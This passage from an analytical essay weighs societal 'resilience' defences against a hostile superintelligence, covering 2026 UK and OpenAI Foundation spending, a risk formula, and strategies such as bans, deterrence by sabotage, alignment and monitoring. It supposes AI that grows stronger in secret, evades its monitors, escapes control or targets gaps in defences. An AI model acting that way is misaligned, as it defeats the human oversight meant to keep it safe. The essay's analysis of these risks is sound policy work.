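A patch that a superintelligence eventually gets around might still slow it down. How much this helps depends on what people do with the time. If each year of delay brings a 10% chance that somebody discovers the AI and shuts it down, a three-year delay gives a 27% chance of stopping it, but six months gives only about 5%. Seth Herd guesses that such defences would add months or years, a range that includes both of these delays. The delay doesn't help if nobody is looking for the AI, and an AI that is secretly getting stronger may benefit from it more than people do.

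A safeguard can also delay an attack without delaying the development of the AI that would carry it out. DNA screening might slow an AI trying to obtain a pathogen, but it does not postpone the day a company finishes building that AI. Screening therefore does not help researchers who need ten more years to learn how to make AI trustworthy, unless it prevents an earlier disaster that would have interrupted their work.

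Even a small chance of failure might also make an AI hesitate, as Buterin argues, but only if it had a great deal to lose.

The benefits that don't involve a superintelligence are much more certain. Sotos mentions an encyclopedia that lists 165 epidemics in the twentieth century. Cleaner air and faster vaccines would have helped against many of them. Software flaws also need fixing whether or not a superintelligence ever exists. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

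### Who paid for resilience in 2026

Two days later the British government announced a package of spending on AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four sums for security that add up to £415 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
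- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence

OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the laboratory with up to £200 million more, in credits and access to their models rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

About 70% of the £415 million is for defending against biological and computer attacks, whoever carries them out. Some of it targets listed threats, since the biosecurity money includes treatments and other countermeasures for "priority pathogens". The budget, a few days later, included another £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This item is the most directly aimed at an AI acting as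 the adversary. James Mackay, who runs MetaCompliance, welcomed the package but told the magazine that using AI to patch flaws solves only part of the problem, because many attacks start with a person's mistake. He is right, though his company sells security training and so has an interest in making this point.

The largest promises have come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That is about half a percent of the $25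 billion, but about 17 times what the foundation gave away in 2024, going by the figure in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

The programme favours defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. These are better value against a capable attacker than a vaccine for a listed disease. Software patching is weakest at organisations that can't afford to defend their own computers, and the programme will help them too.

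OpenAI's commercial side is also selling and subsidising defences. In September it committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, as it launched its most advanced model, Astra, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). In May it began giving vetted developers and American government partners access to a specialised biology model (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Both efforts aim to get capable AI to defenders early, though OpenAI is also one of the companies creating the need for that head start.

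### Fire doesn't look for the gap

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants the world to adopt a "resilience-style approach" to AI safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm*. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explains the approach by comparing AI to fire and electricity. Fire burned down cities until people developed hydrants, fire brigades and building codes, and electricity killed people until they had insulated wires and circuit breakers. "There is no way to align fire," he told an interviewer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, comments that the word "resilience" presents AI's advance as inevitable, something for society to withstand.

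The comparison works for accidents and for most human misuse. It fails for a highly capable adversary, which, unlike a fire, can study the defences, target the gaps and adapt as protection improves. Zaremba doesn't rely on the comparison alone, since keeping control of AI models is one of his programme's four areas. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought safety depended mainly on *alignment*, meaning making an AI pursue the goals people intend, and that he now considers this "only one part of the puzzle".

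The danger is that people who feel resilient will take more risks. The chance of a catastrophe caused by a hostile superintelligence can be written as

risk = b × h × s

where b is the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, h the chance that it is hostile if they do, and s the chance that a hostile one succeeds. Suppose these are 50%, 20% and 90%, so the risk is 9%. Patches that cut s to 88% reduce the risk to 8.8%. But if the patches also reassure people enough to raise b from 50% to a little over 51%, the whole benefit is gone.

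False confidence matters much less when patches work. If they cut s to 45%, the risk would halve, and b would have to reach 100% to cancel the gain. False confidence is therefore most worrying for defences that impress the public and do little against the AI. Nobody has measured whether spending on resilience makes governments or companies bolder about AI. The managers who launched Challenger because it had a second seal reasoned this way, but we can't tell from one case how often people do.

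A related objection is that the money for patches could reduce the risk more if it were spent on alignment research. In the same example, lowering h from 20% to 19% cuts the risk by 0.45 percentage points, more than twice as much as the patches do. If research that achieved this cost the same as the patches, someone who cared only about superintelligence should fund the research. In practice, the two rarely compete so directly. An engineer who installs air filters can't easily switch to training AI models, and a health ministry that cancelled the filters wouldn't spend the money on alignment. But politicians' attention is scarcer than money, and politicians who have just announced a biosecurity laboratory may feel that they have dealt with AI.

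Sotos fears the opposite mistake, and writes that it would itself be an existential threat if concern about superintelligence drew effort away from biotechnology. Whose worry is more justified depends on how likely a hostile superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive, and he and his opponents disagree about both.

### Stopping the adversary, or preparing for it

People who doubt that patches are enough want to change b or h instead, but each of their proposals could fail in a different way.

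| Approach | What it lowers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Not building superintelligence | b | One country or company builds it anyway |
| Deterrence between states | b | Rivals miss a project, or a threat leads to war |
| Alignment | h | Training fails and nobody notices |
| Monitoring and restricting the AI | s | The AI evades its monitors |
| Patching society's weak points | s | The AI uses a route that is still open |

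Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence, at least for now. If they are right that some unforeseen route would always remain, s stays close to its original value whatever defenders do, and lowering b is the obvious choice. Sotos nearly agrees in a footnote, where he calls a civilisation that is unable to build a superintelligence the best defence against one, though he means this as the logical extreme of limiting tools. A ban would still leave the weaker AI that might help small groups, so the case for patching against people would remain.

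Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think voluntary pauses by companies can't end the race, because governments see AI as a way to military dominance. They propose that states deter one another. If one country rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project by secretly spoiling the AI's training or, at the extreme, bombing the data centres. Rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the country to control its AI or to lose control of it. The proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, borrows from nuclear deterrence and is named after mutual assured destruction.

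Deterrence through sabotage has an advantage over patching, since saboteurs only need to find the project in time, not foresee what a superintelligence would do. Finding it may be difficult if the decisive advance comes from a better method rather than a bigger data centre, and deterrence does nothing about an AI that has already escaped. A state that wrongly believed its rival was close to success might also start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest clear warnings about how a dispute would escalate, openness about what data centres are doing, and building them far from cities.

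They also dismiss the one-at-a-time approach, writing that AI's challenges are "far too broad, and far too serious, for piecemeal measures". They distinguish tame problems, which have clear limits and a test for success, from wicked ones, where every attempted solution can create new difficulties. Fixing known flaws in an AI company's computers is a tame problem, while stopping a trusted employee from stealing the AI is a wicked one. Yet their plan contains plenty of patches, such as tracking AI chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and having AI companies detect malicious users much as DNA suppliers screen orders. These measures are meant for weaker adversaries, against whom patches work best.

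Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) includes "societal readiness" among several defences against people who misuse AI. Its example is using AI to fix flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that someone who got hold of a dangerous model still couldn't do severe harm. Against an AI that works against its developers, the paper relies mainly on other measures. Developers would train the AI to have the right aims and, in case that fails, limit its access and monitor it constantly, as they would an employee who might be a spy.

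Shah and colleagues plan for an AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new dangers of superintelligence to future work. They say their approach doesn't need to withstand an arbitrarily capable AI, because they expect abilities to grow without big jumps as developers put in more computing power and research. Developers could then test their methods on each generation and correct them before the next. This is reasonable if abilities do grow that way. But Shah and colleagues also think AI might soon speed up its own development, in which case several generations could pass in the time people now take to evaluate one.

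These strategies can conflict. Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can break into an AI company's computers, but those computers need to be as secure as possible to keep AI away from terrorists. If a company fixed every flaw that a foreign intelligence service could use, the service might only be able to threaten missile strikes.
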